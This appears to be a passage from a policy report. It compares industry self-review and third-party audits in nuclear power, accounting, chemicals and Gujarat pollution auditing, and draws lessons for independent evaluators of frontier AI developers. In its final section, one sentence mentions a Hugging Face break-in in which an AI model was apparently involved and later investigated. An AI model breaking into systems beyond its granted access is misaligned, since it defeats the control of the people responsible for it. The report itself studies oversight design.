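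Reviews of good plants have since become lighter. According to the NRC's May 2026 report to other governments, 18 to 25 experts still carry out each full review, now under the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Halfway between full reviews, INPO makes a smaller visit with a basic team of four, adding more people if the plant's record is poor. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's performance data, with one person responsible for about six plants. This approach directs effort to the plants that need it, but INPO depends more on the plants' own data to notice when a good plant is getting worse.

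### What gave the grades force

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it in front of the others. The National Commission quotes one executive as saying that this got the "whole top level of the utility industry" to concentrate on the poor performer. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

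Plants with poor grades also paid more for insurance. Utilities insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can read INPO's assessments and charges less for plants with top grades. The insurer requires any utility that leaves INPO to arrange equivalent oversight. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, which would make insurance hard to get, but by 2007 INPO had never needed to do so.

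Almost nobody else sees the results. INPO circulates useful lessons without the plant's name, and members agree to keep its reports confidential, not to exploit them commercially and to avoid using them in lawsuits. Reviewers can therefore write bluntly without giving a document to a competitor or a plaintiff. But if INPO discovers a breach of the law that a utility was required to report and hasn't, it must make sure the NRC learns of it.

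The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell whether the grades are deserved. Around 2010, at least 80% of plants had a 1 or a 2. INPO says it raised its standards over the years, so a constant share of good grades meant plants were improving. Operating data fit this explanation. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had commercial reasons to keep their plants running. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from its reviews.

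The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently. The best public evidence of how candid INPO was in private comes from a plant where its warnings failed.

### Peach Bottom

In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of Philadelphia Electric about the company's Peach Bottom plant. His letter set out what INPO had told the company's managers over three years. He marked it "private and confidential", but it became public through the NRC's files because the utility's president forwarded it to the agency (Austin, 1988).

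| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive that the problems include supervision, accountability and "culture" |
| December 1985 | INPO calls standards "unacceptably low" and gives the plant a 5 |
| October 1986 | Some improvement, and a 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports that operators were sleeping on duty |
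| September 1987 | INPO finds many of the same problems and gives another 5 |

These reviewers were hard on a colleague, and Pate blamed the right people. Philadelphia Electric had disciplined its operators and replaced the plant's manager, but INPO insisted that the cause was a "defensive" head office where nobody had been held responsible. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that its improvements probably wouldn't last.

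Yet the candour achieved little for more than two years. The National Commission writes that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom's reactors ran for over a year after the plant's first 5 and stopped only when the NRC ordered it. The insurer had no obvious effect either, although the utility had told INPO in November 1984 to send the insurer every evaluation.

The reviewers had also missed the most serious problem. INPO had recorded poor attitudes and weak supervision, but it had not discovered that, according to one witness, everyone in the control room was once asleep at the same time. Operators could avoid being caught by staying awake during a two-week visit. The National Commission credits INPO's inspectors with reporting the sleeping operators and so prompting the shutdown, but Pate wrote in his letter that six contract engineers from General Electric told the NRC after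 failing to get the utility's managers to act. The utility had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional. Pate's version is more reliable, since he was writing within a year of the events and had no reason to play down INPO's part.

INPO even struggled to see the evidence afterwards. Philadelphia Electric refused to show it the interviews from the company's own investigation until Pate insisted, in a long telephone call, that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The interviews showed that the misconduct was more widespread than managers had admitted. According to Pate, the utility's chief operating officer also told him that a consulting firm had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day, he said, the firm's president told him that the problems started at head office and that he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier.

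Pate asked the company to pass his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Several senior executives later lost their jobs, and other utilities understood that INPO could help end a career. INPO gained that reputation after the government had already ordered the plant to shut down.

### Reviews between countries

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators elsewhere to copy the American approach. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams from several countries to review members' plants. Its reports are confidential too, but no single regulator backs it. A WANO team can embarrass a plant's managers in front of their peers, but any further consequences depend on the country.

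Governments review each other under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. Each country writes a report on its own plants and regulator, other members send questions, and the country answers in writing before they all meet, normally every three years. The United States publishes its answers, as the NRC did after its 2010 report. The process involves no plant inspections, and the material is largely self-reported. INPO, for instance, wrote the 2007 account of its own work to accompany the American report.

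Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety lets experts from other countries spot a weak argument or an unanswered question in a government's report, but they can't discover what the government has left out, and the Convention provides no penalty for a poor report. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention to require safety improvements at existing plants. Members settled in 2015 for a declaration that, as the NRC puts it, "does not establish new requirements".

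### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years, and INPO reviewed each plant about every two years, so it had almost certainly sent a team during that time.

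The regulator had missed the corrosion too. In May 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented it, and that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given an inaccurate picture of Davis-Besse, which the agency had rated a good performer.

The peer reviewers are harder to judge because their reports on the plant are confidential. INPO calls the event a "defining moment" and describes how it made every American plant study the failure in safety culture. Its account gives no grades for Davis-Besse or description of what its teams had seen there. They may have missed the corrosion, or noticed signs of it and failed to get the company to act, as at Peach Bottom. These failures would call for different remedies, and the public can't tell which is needed from the industry's lessons alone.

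The earlier reviews of Japan are better documented. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of foreign regulators to review Japan's system. The team judged that Japan's nuclear regulator was effectively independent, although it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team suggested that the law could make this independence clearer, and recommended clarifying how the regulator shared its role with another safety body. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament later blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

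The 2007 team had therefore looked at the right weakness but described it too mildly to alarm anyone. It may have been diplomatic because the Japanese government had invited it, or it may have read the official rules and believed them. It could not have found the most damaging evidence, which dates from 2008, when TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above the height for which it had prepared. TEPCO gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

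### Accountants who reviewed each other

American accountants began a similar system in 1977, after a series of corporate scandals. Every three years, a firm that audited listed companies had another firm check its quality controls and a sample of its audits, then publish an opinion. The firm under review normally chose and paid its reviewer, and the largest firms reviewed one another.

Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and concluded that Andersen's controls gave reasonable assurance that its audits met professional standards. The result became public within weeks of the bankruptcy of Enron, an energy company whose misleading accounts Andersen had approved. Reviewers did not normally examine an audit that was the subject of a lawsuit or investigation. A separate committee of the profession considered those cases, mainly to see whether a firm's controls needed to change. Deloitte's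 opinion may therefore have fairly described the audits it sampled, but it was of little use to investors because it left out the Enron audit.

Other evidence suggests the system was too lenient with the largest firms. None of them had ever failed a review. The profession funded the Public Oversight Board that supervised the system, and in 2000 the profession's representatives refused to pay for special reviews of whether the big firms were complying with independence rules.

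The reviews were more informative for smaller firms. In a 2005 study, Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a critical one, so clients evidently took the opinions seriously. Because there were many small firms, a reviewer could criticise one without expecting it to retaliate in a later review. Retaliation was much harder to avoid among the five largest firms.

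In 2002 Congress replaced peer review for the auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has its own inspectors and gets most of its budget from a compulsory fee on listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and chooses which audits to examine. Its first, limited inspections of the four biggest firms found significant problems at all of them. In 2023 its inspectors found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. The inspectors look for risky audits, so that figure doesn't represent audits in general, but the old peer reviews would have been very unlikely to report one like it.

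Public inspections can also be compromised, even when the inspectors are independent, if a firm knows in advance what they will inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits the Board planned to inspect, partly by hiring the Board's staff, and reworked some of the audit files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, but for years they assessed their own progress without outside audits. The association could expel a company that didn't comply.

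According to research that the National Commission cites, the pressure that executives from leading firms put on lagging firms at industry meetings did more for the programme than the threat of expulsion. This resembles INPO's private meetings, except that executives there had a grade from an inspection team to discuss. Executives who meet to compare their own assessments have much less evidence for judging each other.

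In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They studied thousands of American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals each year. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. They then compared members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that had not joined.

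Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that without real penalties, such a programme can attract poor performers who want a better reputation without paying to improve.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture. The emissions figures were also self-reported, and a company that took the programme seriously might have looked worse because it measured its pollution more honestly. However, a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which tried to account for the differences between members and non-members, reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution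 by about 16% compared with similar plants.

The association began requiring outside certification in the early 2000s. Independent auditors now check members' management systems at head office and at a sample of plants, which makes it harder for a company to claim a system it doesn't have. But each company still selects and pays its certifier, and the certificate doesn't show how much its plants emit.

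### An experiment with paid auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat received false emissions reports despite having outside auditors and measurements. It required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

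- they assigned auditors to factories at random
- they paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover an honest audit
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

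Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year. They reported honestly on the factories under the new rules and kept sending in false readings on the others, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution. Whether they reported honestly depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the others. The worst polluters reduced it most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental auditors in 2015. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together, so a government that copied only the cheapest change might see a much smaller effect.

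### What AI developers would have to copy

INPO is evidence that industry money does not always corrupt a reviewer. Utilities pay for INPO, sit on its board and lend it staff, yet it gave Peach Bottom the lowest possible grade twice. It could be this harsh because no single utility could choose a different reviewer or cut off INPO's income. Each utility pays a share based on how many plants and reactors it has. Gujarat's central fund and the fee that supports American audit inspectors give reviewers similar protection. Under the old arrangements in accounting and in Gujarat, the reviewer needed to please the company it was judging.

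AI evaluators are still in that position, because they need each developer to invite them back. A fund that every frontier developer had to pay into could cover the evaluators' work and computing credits, but a developer could still refuse them access. New York already plans to charge large developers for the office that will receive their reports.

Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified evaluators and each has its own speciality. Repeat checks would be easier. A second team could redo a random part of the first team's work, without telling the developer or the first team in advance which part. The second team would need the original transcripts and software, since two honest teams can get different scores from the same model. Brundage and colleagues propose paying for independent checks on the quality of audits. They also propose a non-profit body, modelled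 on the accounting board, that would discipline auditors under government-approved standards. Neither exists yet for frontier AI.

Reviewers also need to see the work itself, as INPO's teams do when they watch a crew handle a simulated emergency. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in without being able to question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. Permanent evaluators could see more of the work, and they would be harder to fool than a team that visits for two weeks every two years. Peach Bottom suggests that they should also be able to hear from contractors and junior staff without going through managers.

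Whether to keep reviews secret is a harder choice for AI developers. Confidentiality helped utilities accept harsh criticism from INPO, and it might persuade AI companies to let rivals' engineers join a review team. But American nuclear utilities competed little with one another when they founded INPO, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers. The National Commission expected trade secrets and competition law to cause problems even in the oil industry. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, asks in the subtitle of the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why the system works and why it can't be replicated. AI companies are also asking the public to trust them now, and a private grade would give the public no reason to do so. Gujarat's auditors became honest without any publicity, so one compromise would be to send full reports to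 a regulator and publish only the grade and the main reasons for it.

Finally, somebody must be able to act on a bad report. No insurer has the influence over AI developers that the utilities' own insurer has over nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers some influence by buying AI only from companies with explicit insurance for its risks. The chief executives of xAI and Microsoft have joined those of Anthropic and OpenAI in expressing support for embedded evaluators, which could be the start of the kind of peer pressure INPO relies on. But Philadelphia Electric's managers resisted peer pressure, repeated warnings and a failing grade until the NRC closed their plant. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market. In the United States, no regulator would have the power to shut down a frontier model if an evaluator gave its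 developer the equivalent of a 5.
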